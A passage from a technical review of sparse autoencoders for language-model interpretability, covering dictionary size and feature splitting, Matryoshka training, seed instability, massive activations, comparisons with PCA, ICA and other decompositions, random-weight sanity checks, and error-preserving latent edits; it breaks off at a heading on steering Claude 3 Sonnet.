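Researchers choose the number of latents, and their choice changes what the latents represent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any number of latents gives canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features, none of which can be divided into smaller parts.

Stitching tests completeness by moving latents from a large autoencoder into a small one, along with their encoder vectors and dictionary directions. If the small autoencoder's error falls, the added latent carried information that the small one lacked, and it is called a novel latent. If the error rises, the small autoencoder already represented that content and now counts it twice. Such a latent can instead replace the similar ones in the small dictionary, so it is called a reconstruction latent.

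Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted latents by similarity. In GPT-2, adding novel latents, those whose directions had a similarity below 0.7 with everything in the smaller dictionary, tended to lower the error. By adding these and then swapping groups of the others, the researchers moved in steps from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288, and the error fell on average at each step. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports that Leask and colleagues found only about a third of the latents to be novel when a dictionary doubles in size.

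Leask and colleagues tested whether latents have smaller parts by training a second sparse autoencoder, a meta-autoencoder, on the dictionary directions of the first. It represents each direction as a sparse sum of more basic ones. For example, it decomposed the direction of a latent for Einstein into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. These basic directions resembled the latents of smaller autoencoders.

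Sparsity can produce composite latents. If objects have one of three colours and one of three shapes, six latents can describe them all, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active latent per object. It is sparser, but it does not represent colour and shape separately.

The Einstein result shows only that the latent's direction is close to a sum of other directions, which is expected if related concepts have related directions. The host model could still represent Einstein as a single unit. The meta-autoencoder is also trained to find sparse sums, so its parts are open to the same doubts as the latents it divides.

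### Splitting, absorption and Matryoshka training

In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one, which often happens as a dictionary grows. For instance, separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks may replace a single latent for punctuation. Each new latent may be easy to understand, but the general concept no longer has its own latent.

Feature absorption, seen earlier in the Detroit example, is harder to notice because the general latent remains but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. Bussmann and colleagues found a clear case in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent responded to "she", "girl" and names such as "Sue" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not respond to "Lily", which had its own latent.

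Training favours this because it makes the code sparser. Suppose that the direction p represents "female" and a perpendicular direction c represents whatever is specific to "Lily", both with length one. The activation for "Lily" is p + c. Two latents with directions p and c would each have a value of 1, giving the code an L1 norm of 2. A single latent with direction (p + c)/√2 would need a value of only about 1.41. Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second has a lower L1 norm and uses one latent instead of two. The new latent still carries the information that Lily is female, since its direction includes p, but anyone who uses the general latent to detect female words will miss "Lily".

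Bussmann and colleagues' response is Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls. The autoencoder has to reconstruct each activation several times, using only its first m₁ latents, then its first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

L = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖², summed over the chosen sizes m,

where x̂_m uses only the first m latents. Sparsity comes from a BatchTopK encoder in their language-model tests on Gemma-2-2B.

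In the example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "female" latent but not the one for Lily. If the "female" latent is inactive on "Lily", the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the latent is active, only c is missing and the error is 1. Absorption now increases this error, so the "female" latent should stay active. On synthetic data with a hierarchy of features, a Matryoshka autoencoder recovered the general features without gaps, but a standard autoencoder did not, even though it had exactly as many latents as there were features.

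On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 latents active on average, Matryoshka autoencoders had much less absorption and less overlap between dictionary directions than standard ones. They were also better at detecting and removing concepts, but they explained slightly less variance and took somewhat longer to train. HierarchicalTopK, a related method that nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary size, explained 1.6 percentage points less variance than TopK at the same L0 but had less than a third as many unstable latents (see the table above).

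However, nesting may make hedging worse because the smallest dictionary inside a Matryoshka autoencoder has too few latents to represent all the features. The general latents could therefore have fewer gaps but less accurate directions.

### No unique set, or partial samples of a larger one

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

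A more optimistic reading of the same results is that the dictionaries are incomplete but not arbitrary. A host model may have far more features than any dictionary has latents, so each run finds a different part of a larger set. This would explain why latents that appear in only one run are often interpretable, and why large dictionaries contain information that small ones lack.

Simple random sampling does not explain the overlap between runs, however. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders and found that about 35% of a run's latents appeared in none of the other eight. If each latent had an independent 42% chance of appearing in any other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. They also found less overlap between larger dictionaries, whereas random sampling from a fixed set predicts more, because each larger dictionary would cover more of the set.

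A modified version can account for both findings. Every run might find the same common features and then fill its remaining latents with rare ones, drawn from an enormous number of possibilities. Larger dictionaries would then contain a larger share of rare features and so overlap less. In Paulo and Belrose's data, the latents that were active least often were indeed the ones that no other run shared, but a significant number of unshared latents were active quite often, so rarity is only part of the explanation.

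Some latents are repeatable as a group even though the individual latents are not. This can happen when several features lie in one plane, or a property lies along a curve, because two runs can then describe the same content with different directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* interprets seed instability as a choice among many valid ways to cover the same shape. Gerasimov and colleagues' shared subspaces are direct evidence for this interpretation, at least in GPT-2.

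Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to build a more repeatable dictionary. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as a standard one. But the training also moved some latents towards directions that other runs rarely find, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction and don't arise only from the random seed.

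## Comparisons with other methods on real activations

Sparse autoencoders leave part of each activation unexplained, and repeated runs give partly different dictionaries. They could still be the best way to decompose activations if the alternatives do worse, so researchers have run several other methods on activations from the same host models.

A comparison between methods can be unfair even when they are applied to the same model. A method will usually reconstruct activations better if it stores more directions or uses more of them per activation. Methods also differ in how much data and compute they use, and supervised methods use labels, which sparse autoencoders don't have.

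### Early comparisons with PCA and ICA

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues used a language model to describe sparse autoencoder latents, PCA components and ICA components, and scored all the descriptions in the same way. The descriptions of latents scored higher on average.

"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" tested how many components had to be changed to alter Pythia-410M's answer to a question about who received an object. Moving the model's output equally far took fewer autoencoder latents than PCA components. An autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty did worse than the sparse one, so the sparse autoencoder's advantage over PCA did not come only from having more directions.

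Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, did not test PCA or ICA because earlier studies had found them weaker. However, Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, point out that the 2023 study used a standard ICA program that is unreliable on language model activations.

### Massive activations and explained variance

Explained variance is the natural score for comparing sparse autoencoders with PCA, but a few very large activations can dominate it. Many language models produce massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. They help create attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever their content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the first PCA direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the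 variance in the middle layers of the models studied.

Suppose the first PCA direction accounts for a share w of the variance. The fraction of variance unexplained then splits into two parts:

FVU = w · FVU_first + (1 − w) · FVU_rest

Autoencoders reconstruct the first direction almost perfectly, so the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is close to (1 − w) · FVU_rest, where w is the first direction's share of the variance. For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 99.89%. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained, yet their total FVU was only 0.04%. PCA with 65 components would look almost as good, with a total FVU of about 0.07%, although it leaves 59% of the remaining variance unexplained.

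The distortion depends on how researchers prepare the activations. In the public Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, the error outside the first direction was typically 2.1 times the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). For the older Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the ratio was at most about 1.05. OpenAI's autoencoders divide each activation by its length before encoding it, which keeps long activations from dominating the score.

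A single dominant direction can also make the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) misleading in vision models. In DINOv2, the first direction accounted for 96.2% of the variance across image patches. An autoencoder had a total FVU of 1.3% but left 34% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

### PCA with 64 coefficients

Delisle and Tan compared how well autoencoders and two forms of PCA explain the variance outside the first principal direction. Fixed PCA used the next 64 directions for every token. Per-token PCA chose the 64 largest coefficients for each token from all directions except the first. The TopK autoencoders had 64 active latents per token and four latents per dimension. The table gives the FVU outside the first direction at the middle layer of each model.

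| Model | Fixed PCA | Per-token PCA | TopK autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Pythia-70M | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| Pythia-160M | 44% | 30% | 15% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66% | 53% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 74% | 64% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 47% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 43% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 44% | 21% |

The autoencoder had lower error than PCA on all nine models, even though PCA had a slight advantage because its 64 coefficients did not have to cover the first direction. These errors are for activations from the autoencoders' training set, but the autoencoders did about equally well on new text.

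Comparing per-token PCA with fixed PCA shows how much of the autoencoder's gain comes from choosing different components for each input. Per-token PCA is a sparse code whose directions are perpendicular, so it has no more directions than dimensions. Switching to it from fixed PCA gives part of the autoencoder's total improvement over fixed PCA, ranging from 23% on Pythia-6.9B to 57% on Pythia-70M. The rest comes from the autoencoder's dictionary, which is trained for sparse codes and has more directions than dimensions.

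A separate experiment on GPT-2 varied the size of the dictionary. With two, four and eight latents per dimension, the FVU outside the first direction was 17.6%, 14.9% and 13.1%, so each doubling lowered the error by 12% to 15%. The experiment did not test one latent per dimension, but if the trend continued down to that size, the error would be about 21%, still well below the 36% of per-token PCA. Most of the advantage over PCA would then come from learning directions suited to sparse codes, and a smaller part from having many of them.

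### When several latents share the dominant direction

The dominant direction also affects which latents seem important. Let v be the first PCA direction and u a direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. An autoencoder could represent 100v with a single latent along v. It could also use two latents with directions 0.6v + 0.8u and 0.6v − 0.8u, each with a value of about 83, and their u components would cancel. Both codes are exact, and nothing in a TopK encoder that allows two active latents favors the first.

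Removing one of the two latents leaves 50v and about −67u. This halves the intended signal and adds a large component along u. Either latent can therefore seem very important to the host model, even though the split between them is arbitrary.

Delisle and Tan found that 38 to 106 latents per dictionary share the dominant direction in real autoencoders. They ranked latents by how much the host model's prediction loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, only 5.5% of the 50 most important latents had a match in another training run, compared with 47% of the whole dictionary. Removing just the part of each top latent outside the dominant direction reproduced 97.5% of the rise in loss, as expected if these parts normally cancel out and removing one breaks the cancellation.

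An L1 penalty favours the single latent because, in the example, that latent's value is 100, while the values of the pair sum to about 167. Adding this penalty to a TopK autoencoder on GPT-2 raised the share of top latents with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction or L0. This may also help explain why ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more repeatable in the earlier comparisons.

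A simpler remedy is to subtract the first PCA direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. Delisle and Tan found that this reduced the remaining error by 34% on Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% on the other models. On Qwen, the gain was almost the same when they removed one latent to offset the extra PCA coefficient. Sparse codes thus seem to work best when a dense component represents what is large and present in all activations.

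With the remedy applied, between 44% and 68% of latents had a match in another run, about the same as before. Massive activations therefore explain why the top-ranked latents are unstable in these models, but not why the dictionary as a whole depends on the random seed.

### ICA with a more reliable implementation

Liu and Han made three changes to FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm, to make it work on language models. They divided each activation by its length, which reduces the influence of massive activations. They accepted a layer once 95% of its components had stabilised instead of waiting for all of them. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again. On GPT-2 Small, the first two changes increased the number of usable layers from 2 to 10 out of 12.

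Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for directions along which activations have a non-Gaussian distribution, and sparse features tend to produce such distributions. Liu and Han found that activations were also less Gaussian along the decoder directions of public sparse autoencoders than along random directions, although these autoencoders are not trained to find such directions.

The researchers sampled 50 ICA components from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Annotators, who could test their ideas on new prompts, gave usable labels to 142 of the 150 components and were highly confident of 127. The labels ranged from single words to video-game language and repeated section headings. The annotators did not label a matching sample of sparse autoencoder latents, so the results do not show which method is easier to interpret.

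A sparse-probing test compared ICA, PCA and public sparse autoencoders. For each of eight text-classification datasets, the researchers selected the few components from each method that best separated the classes and trained a classifier on only those. They averaged the results over two layers per model, such as layers 12 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B. ICA was competitive with the sparse autoencoders and consistently better than PCA.

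The comparison with PCA is more controlled, because neither ICA nor PCA can have more components than dimensions and both give dense codes. Looking for non-Gaussian directions can therefore improve on PCA without an overcomplete dictionary. In the comparison with sparse autoencoders, the conditions were unequal and mostly favoured the autoencoders. ICA used one million activations per layer and at most 2,304 components on Gemma-2-2B, while the public dictionary had about 16,000 latents. Smaller nested dictionaries from a Matryoshka autoencoder did worse than ICA at layer 12.

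In a second test, Liu and Han removed the components most associated with a class and measured the effect on classifiers for that class and for others. Ideally, this should affect only the classifier for the chosen class. ICA did better than the public autoencoders when the researchers removed a small or medium number of components, but the autoencoders matched or overtook it at larger numbers. Removing the same number of components is not quite the same intervention for both methods, because 100 components are about 4% of a full ICA basis for Gemma-2-2B but 0.6% of a dictionary with 16,000 latents.

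ICA and sparse autoencoders also find partly different features. Some ICA components had directions close to those of autoencoder latents, with cosine similarities around 0.7, while others had a similarity of at most 0.1 with every latent. An autoencoder could still represent such a component through several latents. ICA values also tended to vary smoothly over related words, such as "bank", "deposit" and "cash", whereas individual latents often responded to a single word.

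### Factorising groups of neurons

Shafran and colleagues applied semi-non-negative matrix factorisation to MLP neuron activations, with the sparsity constraint on the dictionary rather than the code. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, each direction can use only 1% of the neurons, so it defines a small group of neurons that tend to be active together.

The researchers fitted 100 directions per layer to only 200 sentences about 20 concepts. A language model described the text on which each direction was strongest, then wrote new sentences with and without the described concept. More than three quarters of the directions responded more strongly to the sentences with the concept. They separated the two kinds of sentence about as well as public sparse autoencoders did, and better than autoencoders with 100 latents trained on the same sentences.

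For the steering test, the researchers amplified each direction while the model continued the words "I think that". A language model gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how well it expressed the concept and one for fluency. The factorisation beat both kinds of autoencoder at every tested layer, but the effects were modest. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average combined score ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23.

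The small autoencoders had the same number of components as the factorisation and were trained on the same data, and the researchers trained 252 of them to find good settings. But 100 latents is far fewer than the number of neurons, and training on so little text was unstable. Factorisation worked better in this setting, but the test gives little evidence about large dictionaries trained on billions of tokens.

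The comparison with large public autoencoders has a different weakness. The researchers took 100 random latents from each autoencoder but derived the factorisation from sentences written to illustrate particular concepts, which may be easier to express in text than the properties that random latents represent. The public autoencoders also decomposed MLP outputs rather than neuron activations.

The factorisation can show how related concepts share neurons. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the neurons shared by all seven weekday directions raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score and usually lowered the others. This resembles feature splitting in sparse autoencoders, but in the factorisation the general and specific parts correspond to identifiable groups of neurons.

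### Stored activations as a dictionary

Researchers can also build a dictionary without gradient descent. In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations* (ITDA), Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) built dictionaries from the activations themselves. Their program tries to reconstruct each activation in turn from those already in the dictionary, and adds the ones it reconstructs worst.

Matching pursuit computes a code by picking the direction with the largest dot product with the activation, subtracting that direction's contribution, and repeating on what remains. With the earlier directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), it reconstructs the activation (1, 1) by first taking 1.4 of the third direction, which leaves (0.16, −0.12). It then takes 0.16 of the first direction, which leaves (0, −0.12). Unlike a one-pass encoder, the algorithm accounts for overlap between directions as it goes.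 But it never undoes its first choice, so it misses the exact code (1, 1, 0), which has only two nonzero entries.

Leask and colleagues reported that ITDA needs about 1% of the training time and data of a sparse autoencoder. On some models it reconstructed activations as well as sparse autoencoders did, but it was usually somewhat worse. In Liu and Han's sparse-probing test, ITDA consistently did worse than ICA, which also needs little training. The extra training of a sparse autoencoder therefore seems to improve the dictionary, though perhaps not in proportion to the added time and data.

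### Predicting what a component does

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose compared sparse autoencoders with transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input. They trained both on the same models and data and found that the transcoders' latents were significantly more interpretable.

This result doesn't show that transcoders decompose activations better, because they can leave out information that the MLP ignores, some of which may be hard to describe. The reconstruction errors also aren't directly comparable, since an autoencoder reconstructs its input while a transcoder has to reproduce a nonlinear computation. A researcher who wants to know everything present in an activation would still need an autoencoder or another method for decomposing activations.

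Paulo and colleagues also added a linear path from the transcoder's input to its output, so the latents only had to represent what this path missed. Reconstruction improved and the latents remained as interpretable as before. This and the results from subtracting the first PCA direction suggest that sparse latents work better when they don't have to represent everything.

### Probing and steering with labels

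If a researcher already knows which concept to look for, a linear probe on the raw activations is an obvious alternative to a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder computes its latents from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. The latents could still help if labels are scarce, because a probe that uses a few relevant latents has fewer weights to learn.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder latents with standard methods on more than 100 classification datasets, including cases with few examples, rare classes, wrong labels, and differences between training and test data. The probes on latents did better on some datasets. But adding them to a set of standard methods, and choosing among all of these using validation data, did not consistently improve results over the standard methods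 alone.

Massive activations do not seem to explain this result. Delisle and Tan found that removing the dominant direction changed average probing accuracy across four tasks by less than one percentage point on every model. A better inference method does not seem to help much, since sparse coding gave little or no improvement over raw activations in the earlier tests on Pythia and Gemma.

A common supervised method for steering is difference-in-means. It takes the average activation on text that contains a concept and subtracts the average on text that doesn't:

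w = mean(x with the concept) − mean(x without the concept)

The result of difference-in-means may also include other properties that differ between the two sets of text. Even so, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found it among the best methods for detecting concepts in AxBench, a benchmark for concept detection and steering in Gemma 2 models. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

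The supervised methods had labelled examples, so the methods were not compared on the same data. Researchers can have this advantage in practice when they know the concept and can write examples of it. But labels don't always lead to better results. In Shafran and colleagues' steering tests, unsupervised factorisation often matched or outperformed difference-in-means directions computed from 72 sentences with each concept and 72 without it.

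The choice of latents also affects steering results. Delisle and Tan tried to change a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five latents selected from the 50 most important. This never worked on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded latents aligned with the dominant direction, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases respectively. But on Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was about 65% with or without the exclusion. Massive activations are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the poor results in AxBench, which used Gemma 2. A more important reason may be that AxBench chose latents by what they detect instead of what they promote.

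### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that these negative results don't measure how well a dictionary serves its main purpose. Most come from tasks where researchers already know which concept they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody thought to label, which a probe cannot do.

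Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, which is an advantage over supervised baselines but not over other unsupervised methods, such as ICA and semi-non-negative factorisation. Annotators could also describe most of the ICA components they examined. However, an overcomplete dictionary can list more concepts than ICA, which is limited to one component per dimension and so is less suited to finding large numbers of rare or specific concepts. Liu and Han themselves recommend ICA as a first look that takes little computation, not as a replacement for sparse autoencoders.

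Researchers looking for new concepts also need to trust what they find. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents that affected the model most had no match in another run, and these are the latents a researcher might examine first. Excluding latents aligned with the dominant direction raised the share with a match to 77.5%, so researchers can largely correct this problem once they know about it.

Simple methods also work for some discovery tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find misleading patterns and labelling errors in datasets, but then got similar results without a sparse autoencoder. A stronger test of Peng and colleagues' argument, which none of the comparisons above ran, would be to give several unsupervised methods the same data and compute, then count how many new concepts researchers found with each and later confirmed.

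### Which advantages survive a fair comparison

The unsupervised comparisons differ in what they held equal, and none of them matched compute.

| Comparison | Components stored | Components used per input | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA and TopK autoencoders (Delisle and Tan) | One and four per dimension | 64 for both, plus the first direction for PCA | 1 million and 5 million activations |
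| ICA and public autoencoders (Liu and Han) | At most 2,304 and about 16,000 on Gemma-2-2B | All and a few, but equal numbers in each probe | 1 million activations and, for Gemma Scope, 4 to 16 billion tokens |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation and small autoencoders (Shafran and colleagues) | 100 for both | No limit and a few | The same 200 sentences |

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations clearly better than other methods when the number of active components is limited. Part of this advantage comes from choosing components separately for each input, since PCA also improves when it can do this. Most of the rest probably comes from training the directions to suit sparse codes, with a smaller gain from each doubling of the dictionary.

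Overcompleteness matters more for coverage. A larger dictionary can represent more concepts than ICA can. It also gives researchers more relevant latents to combine, which may be why the public autoencoders caught up with ICA when the researchers removed many components.

Sparse autoencoders' advantage in interpretability is less certain. In the 2023 comparison, descriptions of their features scored higher than descriptions of ICA components, but a more reliable version of ICA now performs about as well as public sparse autoencoders in sparse probing, with far fewer components and less data. Nobody has repeated the 2023 scoring with the improved ICA, so the original result could still hold. For detecting or steering concepts that researchers can already label, sparse autoencoders have little advantage, because probes, difference-in-means and prompts do at least as well with less compute.

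## Random controls and interventions on the model

A sparse autoencoder could beat PCA and ICA and still not describe how the host model works. To test this more directly, researchers can replace learned weights with random ones and check whether the usual scores fall. They can also change the values of latents while the host model runs and check whether its behaviour changes as expected from the latents' descriptions.

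### Good reconstruction with the wrong dictionary

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with synthetic activations made from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000, which is closer to what researchers see in language models.

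When all features were equally frequent, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. With unequal frequencies, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

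A wrong dictionary can reconstruct this well because it has 3,200 directions in a space of only 100 dimensions. The closest of 3,200 random directions to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, so that direction accounts for about 12% of the vector's squared length. An encoder that can choose 20 directions can therefore rebuild a large part of an activation without finding any of the features that produced it.

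The test is also near the limit of sparse recovery. The bound from the theory section, k ln(m/k), gives 20 × ln(160) ≈ 101 dimensions for recovering a code, and these data have 100. The limit doesn't explain the failures with equal frequencies, since TopK found the features there. It may matter more with unequal frequencies, where the rarest features also appear in few training examples.

Korznikov and colleagues made their features independent, but correlated features gave a similar result. On data from SynthSAEBench, with 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three autoencoders. All four explained at least 77% of the variance.

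### Random directions and random encoders

For a language model, Korznikov and colleagues used a test that doesn't require knowing the true features. They trained autoencoders in which some of the weights had to stay random. If a score measures how well an autoencoder has learned the model's features, these versions should score much worse than fully trained ones.

The table shows their results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active on average, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

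| Autoencoder | What stays random | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each direction keeps a similarity of at least 0.8 with a random one | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Dictionary directions | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder vectors | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

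The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the latent most associated with a concept, and guessing gives 0.5. The causal editing score comes from the RAVEL benchmark. In one of its tests, the program replaces some of the latent values for the token "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". The edit should change the model's answer about the country but not its answer about the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts unchanged.

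Korznikov and colleagues also measured interpretability. GPT-4o-mini described 200 random latents, and a second copy used each description to predict which of 100 texts would activate the latent. According to the paper's summary, the predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 87% for the baselines. In the same summary, the trained autoencoder scored 0.72 on both probing and causal editing, while the baselines scored 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on causal editing.

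These are the best results from different baselines. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 but did poorly at causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 but did worse at probing. No single baseline matched full training on every measure.

### Scores and latents

The interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The autoencoders with frozen or soft-frozen decoders had trained encoders, so their latents could learn to respond to meaningful text even if their dictionary directions were random. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. The score therefore depends on what the encoder learns, but a high score is not evidence that the latent's dictionary direction is right.

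Korznikov and colleagues also drew the frozen decoder's random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, rather than uniformly, so they tended to point where activations vary most. With uniformly random directions, explained variance fell from 57% to 43%, but the probing score fell only from 0.69 to 0.67.

The soft-frozen decoder can learn even more, and could contain substantial parts of real features. If r is a latent's random starting direction and f is a feature perpendicular to it, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has a chance of less than 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within reach of any latent, but their calculation concerns exact matches.

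Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the greatest possible similarity from 0.6 to 0.31. This change lowered explained variance from 79% to 69%, the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The downstream scores therefore depend little on how closely directions match features, which supports the paper's main argument.

An edit that changes nothing would get a causal editing score of about 0.5, because it never changes the target fact but leaves all others alone. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The fully trained autoencoders scored only about 0.53 there and 0.51 on a later layer of Gemma, so a baseline could nearly match them without changing any facts. On layer 12 of Gemma, the trained autoencoder scored well above 0.5, but the frozen decoder scored only 0.55.

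Across three random seeds, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The other differences may be real but too small to detect with three seeds. Full training therefore improves the scores, but a good score alone can't show that an autoencoder has found the model's features.

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary autoencoders also stay close to their random starting directions for much of training. After 5% of the training steps, one JumpReLU autoencoder explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved. They suggest, without claiming to have confirmed it, that the encoder may mainly be learning to choose well from an almost random dictionary. They present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates sparse autoencoders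 rather than of the method itself, and recommend that anyone proposing a new type of autoencoder report the same baselines.

### Language models with random weights

Another control randomises the host model instead of the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions: the model before training, a model with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and a model randomised in the same way except that it kept the trained token embeddings.

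As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred. This made the input meaningless, so descriptions of latents should be useless.

A language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder. It was then given texts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens were the ones that activate the latent. For Pythia-6.9B, descriptions of latents from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained model, while the control scored near chance. Explained variance was also often similar for the trained and random models. The scores separated trained from random models better at small sizes such as Pythia-70M.

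This fits earlier work, in which Bricken and colleagues found clearly lower scores for a random one-layer transformer than for a trained one. Adam Karvonen and colleagues also found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. In language, many words and topics are rare, so the text is already sparse in a way that aligns with meaning.

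The latents of random and trained models did differ in kind. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds only to "bridge" has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, it was lower and did not rise in this way.

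A latent that detects a single word is easy to describe, so it can get a high score even when it reflects no learned computation. Even a random transformer gives each token its own vector and passes it along the residual stream, so its activations contain the token's identity. A latent that detects the token describes those activations correctly, but its high score does not show that the model has learned anything.

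Heap and colleagues also consider the stronger possibility that random networks add sparse structure of their own. They show with a toy model that this is plausible, but do not settle on an explanation.

The replies seem to have been informal. According to a comment under the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Karvonen, Samuel Marks and other researchers wrote on Twitter that the results were valid but partly explained by the pipeline for describing latents. Their explanation is consistent with the entropy result, since a pipeline that scores single-word latents as highly as abstract ones won't detect what training adds.

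### Editing a latent while keeping the error

Scores based on activating text cannot show whether later layers use what a latent represents. Interventions can test this. Let h be an activation and z its code. With the dictionary D and the offset b, the autoencoder's reconstruction is b + Dz, and it misses an error e, so

h = b + Dz + e.

To test a latent, a researcher changes the code from z to z′. One option is to replace the whole activation with the new code's reconstruction, b + Dz′. But this also deletes e, and the earlier results for GPT-4 show that deleting e harms the host model's predictions even if the code is unchanged.

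The alternative is to keep the error:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z).

If the reconstruction error is added back, an unchanged code leaves the activation unchanged, so any effect must come from the edit. For example, suppose h is (1.3, 1.6) and the only active latent has direction (0.6, 0.8) and value 2. The reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6) and the error is (0.1, 0). Halving the latent's value gives (0.7, 0.8) with the error added back and (0.6, 0.8) without it.

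Changing only latent i adds (z′_i − z_i) times that latent's dictionary direction to the activation. Raising the latent by a fixed amount therefore adds a fixed vector, as other steering methods do, whatever the encoder outputs. Setting the latent to zero subtracts the encoder's value for it, so an error in that value makes the removal inexact. If a feature has strength 2 and the encoder outputs 1.9, zeroing the latent leaves 0.1 of the feature in the activation.

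Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that keeping the error doesn't make the edited activation natural. They recommend using latent values that occur on real text, comparing the edit with others of the same size, and measuring effects on unrelated behaviour.

### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

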